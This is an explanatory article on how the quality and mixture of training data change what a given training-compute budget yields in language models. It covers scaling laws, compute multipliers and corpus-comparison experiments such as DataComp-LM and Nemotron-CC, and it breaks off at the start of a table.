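# How training data quality and mixture change what a given amount of training compute yields

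## How training data enters the curve from compute to capability

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the network after each batch to improve its predictions. What the model can do depends heavily on the amount of computation used in training and on the text it learned from. Computation is easy to measure, and researchers have known since about 2020 that performance improves with it along fairly regular curves. Two models trained with the same computation can still differ widely because one learned from better chosen text, but differences in text are much harder to quantify.

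This is a practical problem for anyone who has to judge a model from outside. Suppose a company or a government declares how much computation it used to train a model, so that others can judge what the model is likely to be able to do. A rival looks up what earlier models trained with a similar amount could do and expects about the same. If the developer prepared its training text far better than the earlier developers did, the rival will underestimate the model. The rival could correct the estimate if it knew how much better the text was, in units that fit the curve, and whether a correction measured on small models also holds for large ones.

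### Counting the computation

Text reaches the model as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. The model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To predict one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice that much again. This comes to six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens needs

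C ≈ 6ND

floating-point operations (FLOP). C is the training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the rule of thumb was never off by more than about 10%.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a recent example. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters. The developer pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives a compute estimate of 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would make the estimate 21 times too large. The estimate also excludes the reinforcement learning that followed, which ran for four weeks on about 10,500 chips.

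### The scaling law

The usual yardstick during training is loss, the average error in predicting the next token on a stated test text; lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (one set of these runs covered 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP). They found that a short formula described the final losses well:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

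E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which the team then built with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP), the formula gives an extra loss of 0.08 from limited parameters and 0.16 from limited data, on top of E.

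A developer with a fixed budget can buy a bigger model or more tokens. Choosing the best split at every budget leaves a curve that depends on compute alone:

L = E + K · C^(−γ)

This is a scaling curve with exponent γ = αβ/(α + β). With the constants above, γ is about 0.15 and K is about 1,070. The underlying form still fits well. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports an R² of 0.998 for it on the Olmo 3 transformer, so it accounts for nearly all the variation in loss between the runs. Extrapolation is less safe than the good fit suggests, because Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature, with projections from their very small models differing from those from their larger ones.

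D counts tokens regardless of what they contain, so any effect of the corpus (the body of text that a model trains on) must be in the formula's constants. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on program code from GitHub. The best split between parameters and tokens hardly changed. Parameters should grow as C^0.50 on C4 and as C^0.53 on code. These exponents describe how to divide a compute budget, but not how capable a model trained on either corpus will be.

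### How developers prepare a corpus

Most training text starts as a web crawl, a bulk download of public pages. Developers strip out the page layout and then apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents to keep. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, is a small classifier trained to distinguish explanatory Reddit answers and instruction-style text from ordinary web pages. Developers also remove identical or nearly identical documents, a step called deduplication, but they often miss some. DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of 24 trillion tokens, still contains many near-copies.

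The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each source. Chinchilla's was 45% web pages from the MassiveWeb collection, 30% books, 10% C4, 10% news, 4% GitHub code and 1% Wikipedia. These shares are not proportional to the size of the sources. Chinchilla's training included 3.4 epochs, or complete passes, of Wikipedia but only 13% of the available code.

Synthetic text is training text that a language model has written or rewritten. In Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus, rephrased documents make up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens. Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, more selected mixture. Reflection AI gave Beam two such stages. Careful developers also decontaminate their data by removing documents that overlap with the tests they will later use. The usual method looks for matching strings of words, so it misses rephrased copies.

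All these steps can change what a model learns while leaving 6ND exactly where it was.

### The compute multiplier

The effect of training data is naturally expressed as a compute multiplier. A corpus's multiplier is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by training on reference data, divided by the compute needed to reach the same level by training on that corpus. If a model needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a score with the reference data and 10^21 FLOP with the new corpus, the multiplier is 2. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis, the new corpus's curve lies to the left of the reference curve by that factor.

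Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a corpus whose multiplier is 12 performs like a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the reference data. The rival in the opening example would want the second figure. Anson Ho defines effective compute the same way in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, but his efficiency gain includes better algorithms as well as better data. To isolate the effect of data, an experimenter has to hold the architecture fixed. In *Olmo Hybrid*, a hybrid architecture had a fitted B of 83.7, while the standard transformer had 94.9. Anyone who ignored the change of architecture would have attributed the difference to the data.

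Large compute multipliers tend to correspond to small changes in loss because the exponent relating the two is small. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the factor of 12 in the example lowers the loss from 1.91 to 1.84. Cutting the part of the loss above the floor by 10% has the same effect as doubling compute, since (1/0.9)^(1/0.154) is about 2. For the same reason, a 1% error in that part of the loss shifts the multiplier by more than 6%.

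Some papers report a multiplier on data instead of compute. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits a curve of loss against the number of examples for a reference training method at a fixed model size, then uses the curve to estimate how many examples that method would need to match a given result. When the model size is fixed and every token takes the same compute, q times the tokens takes q times the compute. A developer who can also choose the model size may need less compute than that to match the result, and never needs more.

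Effective compute misleads as a budget in the case of distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. This implies a multiplier of about thirty, but only if the compute used to train the teacher is left out. A developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to surpass that model. Synthetic text from a stronger model raises the same accounting problem.

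### When the multiplier stays fixed and when it moves

Whether the multiplier is the same for models of every size depends on which constants of the scaling law the better data changes. If it is the same, it can be measured once on small models and applied to larger ones.

Start with the most intuitive idea, that each token of the better corpus is worth q tokens of the reference corpus. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, formalize it as an effective sample size, the number of tokens times a factor that depends on quality. (In one of their examples, a tenth of the labels in a two-way classification task are wrong at random, and the data are then worth 64% as many clean examples.) Replacing D by qD in the law gives

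L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

A reference model with the same N parameters and qD tokens has exactly this loss. Its compute is 6 × N × qD, which is q times 6ND. This holds for every N and D, so the multiplier is still exactly q when both developers choose their best split, whether at 10^19 or 10^25 FLOP.

If each token counts for q, the best split should need about q times fewer tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares filtering methods by training 53 models on each of 11 corpora, at 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The best ratio stayed at around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter whatever the filter, although the multipliers over unfiltered text reached 4.7. This is some evidence against taking "each token counts for q" literally, but it is not strong, because the team located the best split from the loss on each corpus's own validation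 text and computed the multipliers from benchmark scores. Good data may instead shrink the parameter shortfall and the data shortfall by the same proportion, which fits the results better. The best split then stays the same, K falls while γ does not, and the multiplier is (K1/K2)^(1/γ) at every scale, where 1 marks the reference data and 2 the better corpus.

Things change if the better corpus alters the exponent. Let both curves have the same floor E. A model that spends C on the better corpus has a loss of E + K2 · C^(−γ2). The reference model matches it with a compute C1 such that

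K1 · C1^(−γ1) = K2 · C^(−γ2)

Solving for C1 and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

(K1/K2)^(1/γ1) · C^(γ2/γ1 − 1)

The multiplier still depends on C. With γ1 = 0.10 and γ2 = 0.11, it is proportional to C^0.1, so it grows by 10^0.6, about fourfold, between 10^19 and 10^25 FLOP. An exponent difference of 0.01 would be easy to miss in a noisy experiment. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inversion to architectures. One of its designs has a multiplier of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, with a projected 2.7 at 10^25.

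Floors can differ too, even on a common test text. A filter that throws out nearly everything on some subject leaves a corpus from which no amount of training will teach that subject, and the loss levels off higher. With unequal floors the reference compute becomes

C1 = [K1 / (E2 − E1 + K2 · C^(−γ2))]^(1/γ1)

If the better corpus has the lower floor, the denominator reaches zero at some finite C. The multiplier grows without limit as C approaches that value, because from there on the reference data cannot match the result at any compute. If the better corpus has the higher floor, C1 approaches a fixed value while C keeps growing. The multiplier then falls through 1 towards zero, so a corpus that helped small models makes large ones worse than the reference data would.

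The table compares these cases using illustrative figures, not measurements. The reference curve uses the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, and each better corpus is defined to have a multiplier of 2 at 10^19 FLOP.

| What the better corpus changes | Multiplier at 10^19 FLOP | At 10^22 FLOP | At 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token counts as two | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent larger by a tenth | 2 | 4 | 8 |
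| Floor lower by 0.05 | 2 | 3.5 | 24 |
| Floor higher by 0.05 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

An experimenter who trains only at 10^19 FLOP gets the same answer in every row. Telling the rows apart takes runs at several scales, and it takes a fit that can separate a change of floor from a change of exponent, which is difficult when all the runs are still far above the floor. (At 10^19 FLOP the reference model is about 1.3 above it, so a shift of 0.05 hardly shows.)

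### What a multiplier has to name

Training a model on each of two corpora and testing it on held-back text from the same corpus is not a fair way to compare them, because some text is easier to predict. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on many kinds of text and gave the loss in bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The same model, with the same training compute, scored 0.337 on GitHub code, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. A developer who trained on code and reported the loss on held-back code would therefore appear far ahead of one who trained and tested on web pages, whichever model was more useful. A corpus consisting of one sentence repeated a billion times would give a loss near zero. In the scaling law, E, the floor on the loss, depends on the test text.

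So models trained on the two corpora have to be compared on the same test. Most studies of data use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, but benchmark scores change less smoothly than loss. To get round this, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* fits the scaling law to the loss on each benchmark's correct answers, then fits an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. Each corpus needed its own S-shaped curve, because models trained on different text reached different accuracies at the same loss. Loss is therefore not a full substitute for the score an outsider cares about, even when it is measured on the same test text.

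A multiplier also depends on the benchmark used to measure it. In the same study, a corpus selected for similarity to ten benchmarks had a multiplier over unfiltered text of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. A second corpus, selected for a different group of benchmarks, had a multiplier of 6.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic and professional subjects. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, its multiplier was 0.4, meaning it took more than twice as much compute as unfiltered text to reach the same score.

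The multiplier depends just as much on the reference corpus. One filtered corpus in the study had an average multiplier of 4.7 over the unfiltered pool it came from and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline. Multipliers over different unfiltered pools aren't directly comparable either, because unfiltered Nemotron-CC beat unfiltered DCLM-RefinedWeb at every budget in the comparison.

A compute multiplier can also depend on the amount of compute at which it was measured. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) lets models look up passages from their own training corpus while they answer questions. The average multiplier on MMLU across five model sizes was 4.86, but at the largest size it was 2.88. Applying the average to a bigger model would probably overstate the gain, and averages of this sort are common.

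Smaller choices of method can also matter a great deal. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) estimates how much Arabic text an Arabic-only model would need to match a bilingual model trained on 200 million Arabic tokens. For models with 1.43 billion parameters, tested on ARC-Easy, the estimate was 13.4 times as much when the most accurate saved version of each model was used. Using the version with the lowest validation loss instead raised the estimate to 47.4 times, although bilingual accuracy fell by no more than 0.003 and Arabic-only accuracy by about 0.025. Arabic-only accuracy rose so slowly with more text that making up even this small drop took a great deal of it.

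A developer who declares only a multiplier of 12 therefore tells outsiders very little. A usable figure would come with a baseline, benchmarks and a compute range, such as a multiplier of 1.8 relative to DCLM-Baseline, averaged over ten named benchmarks, at 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Even then, applying it to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would mean extrapolating to 100 times the compute at the top of that range.

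## Experiments that change only the corpus

A controlled experiment on data changes only the corpus. The architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the training recipe (settings such as the optimizer, learning rate and batch size) stay the same. Any difference in benchmark scores then comes from the text, apart from chance variation between runs.

If the recipe also varies, the comparison can rank the corpora wrongly. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each, using about 3 × 10^21 FLOP per model. Across 11 benchmarks, the model trained on C4 averaged 54.8%, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a newer filtered corpus, 56.7%. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had trained models of the same size on the same two corpora with 17% more compute, and these averaged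 50.6% and 54.1%. FineWeb-Edu did better in both pairs, but comparing the first team's C4 model with Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu model would suggest that C4 is better.

### The DataComp-LM test bed

The most thorough public experiment of this kind is *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). It extracted 240 trillion tokens of text from 200 billion web documents collected by the archive Common Crawl from 2013 to 2022, and left out later pages to limit the amount of text written by language models. Researchers select a corpus from this pool, train a model on it with a fixed recipe, and test the model on 53 benchmark tasks. The main measure is a core score, which averages results on the 22 tasks that give a stable signal even for small models, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

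There are five scales, from 412 million parameters at 2 × 10^19 FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters at 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The team ran 416 baseline experiments, which took about 1.2 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The table gives core scores for four corpora. RefinedWeb is an earlier web corpus cleaned with rules and deduplication, and DCLM-Baseline is the team's own.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | C4 | RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline |
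|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 2.0 × 10^19 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 26.6 | 30.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 9.4 × 10^20 | 30.5 | 33.2 | – | 37.1 |
| 6.9 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 44.8 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | – | – | 41.9 | 48.7 |

In this table, DCLM-Baseline reached a core score of 37.1 with 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and C4 reached the same score with 5.7 × 10^21, so the multiplier over C4 is about 6. If DCLM-Baseline's score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute between the two nearest runs, it would match RefinedWeb's 39.7 with about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, a multiplier of about 3.3 over RefinedWeb. At C4's lower score of 30.5, the same method gives a multiplier over C4 of 3.7. The rise from 3.7 to 6 is weak evidence that the multiplier grows, because the learning rate also changed between the model sizes and the team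 did not explore run-to-run variation much.

### What each step of the preparation contributed

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline in four steps and tested alternatives at each one. The first step was to extract text from web pages. Many older corpora used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. At 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, models trained on that text had a core score of 20.7. Two stricter extraction programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, raised the score to 24.1 and 24.5.

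The team then applied RefinedWeb's heuristic filters, which are fixed rules that discard spam and other unwanted pages. It chose these filters because RefinedWeb had outperformed C4 and two corpora that mix in sources like Wikipedia.

The team then deduplicated the corpus. In a separate test at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, deduplication removed 26% of the tokens and raised the core score from 24.7 to 26.8. The team had to choose a minimum length for a repeated passage to count as a duplicate. At 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, the MMLU score was 32.5% with a minimum of 5 tokens and 44.3% with a minimum of 13, while the core score differed by less than a point. The team also changed how it divided the corpus for processing, so the minimum length may not explain the whole difference. Low minimums delete short lines that recur across many pages, such as recipe ingredients or multiple-choice options.

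Removing more duplicates is not always better. A stricter method flagged 85% of the finished DCLM-Baseline as near-copies, yet this corpus outperformed the others.

The last step, the classifier, made the biggest difference. Li and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that scores a document by its words and pairs of neighboring words. They trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents, then kept the top-scoring 10% of the pool. At 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, this raised the core score from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was useful gave 28.6. Selecting pages by PageRank, which measures how prominently other pages link to them, gave 26.1, worse than no selection.

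The choice of good examples used to train the classifier mattered more than the type of classifier. At 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, the core score was 41.0 with instruction-style text and popular Reddit explanations as the good examples, 35.7 with Wikipedia, and 38.3 with the same recipe but no classifier. Favoring pages that resembled Wikipedia therefore made the model worse than not using a classifier. Both classifiers are "quality filters" that keep the top-scoring tenth of the pool, so a short description of the training data could easily make them sound identical.

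At 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, changing only details of the classifier moved the MMLU score from 35% to 44%. At half that compute, models trained with the classifiers and thresholds the team compared all scored between 24% and 29%, where random guessing gives 25%. An experimenter who looked only at MMLU in the smaller runs would have missed most of the effect.

The gain also depended on the training settings. At 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, the classifier raised MMLU from 25.4% to 29.2% with a low learning rate and from 25.5% to 38.3% with a higher one. The higher learning rate therefore added 0.1 points without the classifier and 9.1 points with it, although Li and colleagues say that better data and better training settings give separate gains that add up. The ranking of corpora was more stable than the size of the gaps. Across five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters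 small) at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, DCLM-Baseline always beat RedPajama, another open corpus, which always beat C4. DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 varied from 4.2 to 6.5 points.

Leaked test questions probably do not explain the results. The team deleted the passages that matched MMLU questions and trained again at 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

### Human judgments of quality

Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge the quality of 499 documents as training text, with three people judging each one. The annotators saw the list of benchmark tasks and some worked examples. On average, they agreed with each other 71% of the time.

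The team then found no visible relationship between how well a filter agreed with people and how well the model trained on its selection performed, either in core score or on most individual tasks. It measured agreement by how often a filter scored a document that people liked above one that they disliked. The best and worst fastText filters both reached about 73%. The filter that prompts a language model to judge documents reached 82%, but the model trained on its selection had a core score of about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters exceeded 31.

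The sample of documents was small, and the annotators judged pages one at a time. Li and colleagues suspect that people would assemble a corpus with too little variety, which can't be seen in any single page. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that anyone can judge a corpus by reading a few hundred documents from it.

### Whether small runs predict larger ones

Developers can rarely afford to train a large model on every candidate corpus, so they test the candidates on small models and hope the ranking holds. Li and colleagues compared the core scores of ten data-preparation methods across scales. The correlation with the scores at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP was 0.838 for runs at 2 × 10^19, 0.956 at 2.4 × 10^20 and 0.982 at 9.4 × 10^20. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the small runs reproduce the larger ones' order and relative spacing exactly.)

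Two of the ten methods can be ranked in the wrong order even when the correlation across all ten is high. In the table above, FineWeb-Edu is slightly ahead of DCLM-Baseline in the smallest models but six points behind at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such mistakes are by training models of 14 sizes on each of 25 corpora. The largest models had a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Ranking the corpora by the results of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora was better for the largest models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team also tried eight versions of fitting scaling curves to several model sizes, and none predicted better for the same compute.

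Random variation between training runs is part of the difficulty in comparing corpora. Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their largest models three times with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. For some corpora, the standard deviation between these runs reached 2 points of accuracy on most tasks. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) filters DCLM and FineWeb-Edu further and trains models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. Across three seeds, its results on single tasks varied by as much as 2.4 points, while the overall averages varied by 0.1 to 0.4. A one-point gap between two corpora may therefore be noise on a single benchmark but a real difference when averaged over many tasks.

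### Comparisons with other developers' models

The best-known result from DataComp-LM compares models that differ in more than their corpus. Li and colleagues trained a final model of 6.9 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained with 6.6 times as much compute. Their core scores were 57.1 and 57.6, respectively.

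The 6.6 multiplier does not isolate the advantage of DCLM-Baseline over Meta's data, because the two models also differ in tokenizer, architecture and recipe. Meta trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Li and colleagues on fewer than 400. Developers accept such long training because a small model is cheap to run afterwards, but the last tokens add little capability for the compute they use. Much of the 6.6 could come from Meta's longer training.

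The final corpus also included code and mathematics in addition to DCLM-Baseline. After 2 trillion tokens, the team switched to a more selective mixture, 30% of it mathematics, while lowering the learning rate. Before that late phase, the model scored about 52% on MMLU. The team's model trained on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline had scored 51.9% with less than a seventh of the compute, because its learning rate had already come down. The late phase added more than 11 points, but the mixture and the learning rate changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

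The comparison shows that in 2024 a model trained on public web text could come close to a leading small model with much less training compute. The multipliers of 3 to 6 from controlled experiments are better evidence of how much the corpus contributed.

### FineWeb and newer public corpora

FineWeb is the other main family of public web corpora. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) describes it as 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Several teams have filtered or cleaned it further. FineWeb-Edu keeps the 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rates as most educational. Ultra-FineWeb uses a fastText classifier to keep about a trillion English tokens, and FineWeb-Pro uses a language model to clean the documents. Researchers also still start from the original FineWeb. *UltraX* (2026), which tests methods of editing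 web text, trains on 20-billion-token samples of FineWeb and four other corpora.

DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu differ in both their raw pages and their classifiers, so comparing them directly can't show which one causes a difference in results. *Joint Selection* tests the filter separately by applying the DCLM classifier to FineWeb's pages and comparing the result with other selections from FineWeb. Swapping one finished corpus for another measures the combined effect of everything their makers did, and an outsider needs that measurement to correct a capability prediction.

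In a recent experiment, Nezhurina and colleagues trained models on nine public corpora, at four sizes from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with 300 billion tokens each (2 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP). Models trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ (the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC) and DCLM-Baseline did best. FineWeb-Edu and another web corpus, HPLT-2.0, came next, and the older Pile and SlimPajama ranked below them. This order was nearly the same at every size, and the gaps widened as the models grew. The order of the top three corpora also held at a trillion tokens (about 10^22 FLOP).

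MixtureVitae, a corpus of mainly openly licensed text with a lot of code, mathematics and instruction-style material, was the exception. It ranked near the bottom at 130 million parameters but close to FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion. Nearly all of its catching up came from two benchmarks. It scored 39% on MMLU, compared with 26% for FineWeb-Edu, and 49% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 21%. On the other nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu still led by 64% to 59%. Nezhurina and colleagues think models of this size do better on these two benchmarks when they are familiar with instruction-like text. If so, a single average across all the tasks partly measures how closely the corpus resembles the test format.

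The largest swap of this kind comes from *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which trains models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP per model. The runs differed in 73% of their training text and shared a fixed mix of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia for the rest. The average over ten benchmarks was 57.0% with DCLM-Baseline, 57.8% with the full Nemotron-CC and 60.1% with Nemotron-CC-HQ. On MMLU, the scores were 53.4%, 53.0% and 59.0%, respectively. Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead is well outside the usual variation between seeds, but the full corpus's 0.8-point lead over DCLM-Baseline on the ten-benchmark average is small enough that confirming it would require repeated runs. Part of Nemotron-CC is synthetic, so these figures combine the effects of filtering and rewriting.

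FineWeb-Edu scored only 42.9% on MMLU in the same set of runs. But in the look-up tests of *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.2% with FineWeb-Edu to consult and 74.5% with DCLM. DCLM's advantage in training therefore apparently does not come from containing more of the answers.

### Seven years of corpora and recipes

The experiments described so far compare corpora under one recipe, but an experiment from September 2026 varied both the corpus and the recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked one public corpus and one published model recipe to represent the state of the art. The corpora range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture and training settings.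 The experimenters used the same tokenizer throughout, so only the corpus and the recipe varied.

They trained at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several splits between parameters and tokens and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU and ARC, and plotted score against compute. They read the multipliers off these curves at the reference's score, so a multiplier of 12 at 10^19 FLOP means the newer corpus reached that score with about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

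Each point on these curves averages at least three seeds. The experimenters computed error bars by repeating the whole calculation many times, each time adding random noise of the observed size to the scores. They expect the true uncertainty for the recipes to be larger than these bars because they tuned little besides the peak learning rate.

Between 2019 and 2025, changes to the corpora produced a 12.0-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP, and changes to the recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain. Because such gains compound, it is fairer to compare them in doublings, about 3.6 for the corpora and 1.9 for the recipes. By either measure, the data mattered more in these small runs. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the recipes, because many of the recipe changes in those years were meant to keep very large runs stable and help little at 10^19 FLOP.

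The Pile is a later corpus than OpenWebText but did considerably worse. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and program code, and little of that helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Its greater size was no advantage either, because a model trained with 10^19 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter sees about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repeating any. The experimenters expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. The Pile's multiplier is less certain than the others because the experimenters had to extend its curve beyond the measured points.

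### Why the two multipliers cannot simply be multiplied

The experimenters also compared the 2025 recipe and corpus directly with the 2019 recipe and corpus, and measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The expected gain would be 44 times if the separate gains multiplied, since new data gave a factor of 12.0 and new recipes a factor of 3.7.

Noise does not explain why the separate gains from data and recipes multiply to more than the joint gain. The one-standard-deviation range for the joint gain is a factor of 1.49 to 1.65 a year, or 11 to 20 over the whole period. Even the low ends of the separate ranges, 1.45 a year for data and 1.19 for recipes, multiply to 26 over the same period.

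The multipliers for recipe and corpus don't multiply together, which looks inconsistent with another of the experiment's findings. When the experimenters trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding one number for each recipe to one for each corpus explained 88% of the variance in the OLMES scores.

The answer is that scores and multipliers measure different distances on the graph. A difference in score is the vertical gap between two curves at one budget. A multiplier is the horizontal gap, and it depends on how steep the curves are. Suppose that the 2019 model scores 40 at 10^19 FLOP, that the new corpus adds 5 points, that the new recipe adds 3, and that both together add exactly 8 (these scores are invented). To find each multiplier, reduce the improved model's compute until its score falls back to 40. With the measured multipliers, the three curves look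 like this:

| What is new | Points gained | Multiplier | Points lost per tenfold cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 5 | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Recipe | 3 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Both | 8 | 15 | 6.8 |

The point gains from the two improvements add up exactly, but the model with both has the steepest curve, so its advantage shrinks quickly as compute falls. Its multiplier would be 44 only if it lost 4.9 points for each tenfold cut in compute.

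Steeper curves are plausible here, because the advantage of better data often grows with compute in this range. In the earlier table, for example, DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 widens from 4.9 points to 7.7. The two kinds of improvement may also have some real overlap. The sum leaves 12% of the variance unexplained, and each of the 49 combinations was run with only one seed, so a shortfall in the most important combination could go unnoticed.

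The share of the joint gain credited to data then depends on which improvement comes first. Starting from 2019, if the corpus changes first, data accounts for a factor of 12.0 and the recipe for only 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it accounts for a factor of 3.7 and data for about 4. A funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, plans a similar experiment and would divide the credit with a Shapley decomposition, which averages over the possible orders. Applied to the logarithms of the figures above, since the gains are factors, this method gives about 7 for data and 2.1 for recipes, which multiply to the joint gain of about 15.

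If a developer reports one multiplier for its data and another for its algorithms, each measured separately against an old baseline, anyone who corrects a prediction by multiplying the two may overstate effective compute severalfold. In this experiment, they would overstate it by a factor of three.

### Frontier models, private data and harder tasks

The largest experiment described here that changed only the corpus used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and Beam's pretraining used about 70 times as much. The experiment on seven years of progress went up to only 10^19 FLOP. The ranking of corpora sometimes reverses with more compute.

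Outside researchers can also test only text they can obtain. Li and colleagues note that even developers who release their models, such as Meta, Mistral and Google, describe their training data only in outline. Most public corpora are different selections from the same source, Common Crawl. These experiments include almost no licensed books, purchased data or text commissioned from experts, so a developer that relies on them could have a multiplier well outside the range measured so far.

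Another problem is that most of the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions that a small model can partly answer, and the scoring method can change how models compare. When Li and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of a single answer letter, their model trained with 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP beat the corresponding FineWeb-Edu model by close to 10 points. When they used the probability of the full answer text, the two models scored about the same.

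Models of this size mostly can't solve hard problems or complete long tasks, and a pretrained model's score can poorly predict its performance after further training. The large DCLM model scored 2.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, before instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers, and 52.5% after it. Differences between corpora may also shrink at this stage. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares billion-parameter models pretrained with RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM as their web text and then fine-tuned on examples. The three scored within a point of one another in each of four benchmark categories.

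## Experiments on the share of code, mathematics and other sources

Experimenters can also keep the same sources and change only each one's share of the training text. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, did this with the seven sources of SlimPajama. They trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, or 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP per model. One model used SlimPajama's own shares and one gave every source an equal share. The team used smaller runs to calculate the shares for the other two, to minimize average loss on the seven sources for one model and loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use to align models, for the other.

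| Shares | Core tasks (median) | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
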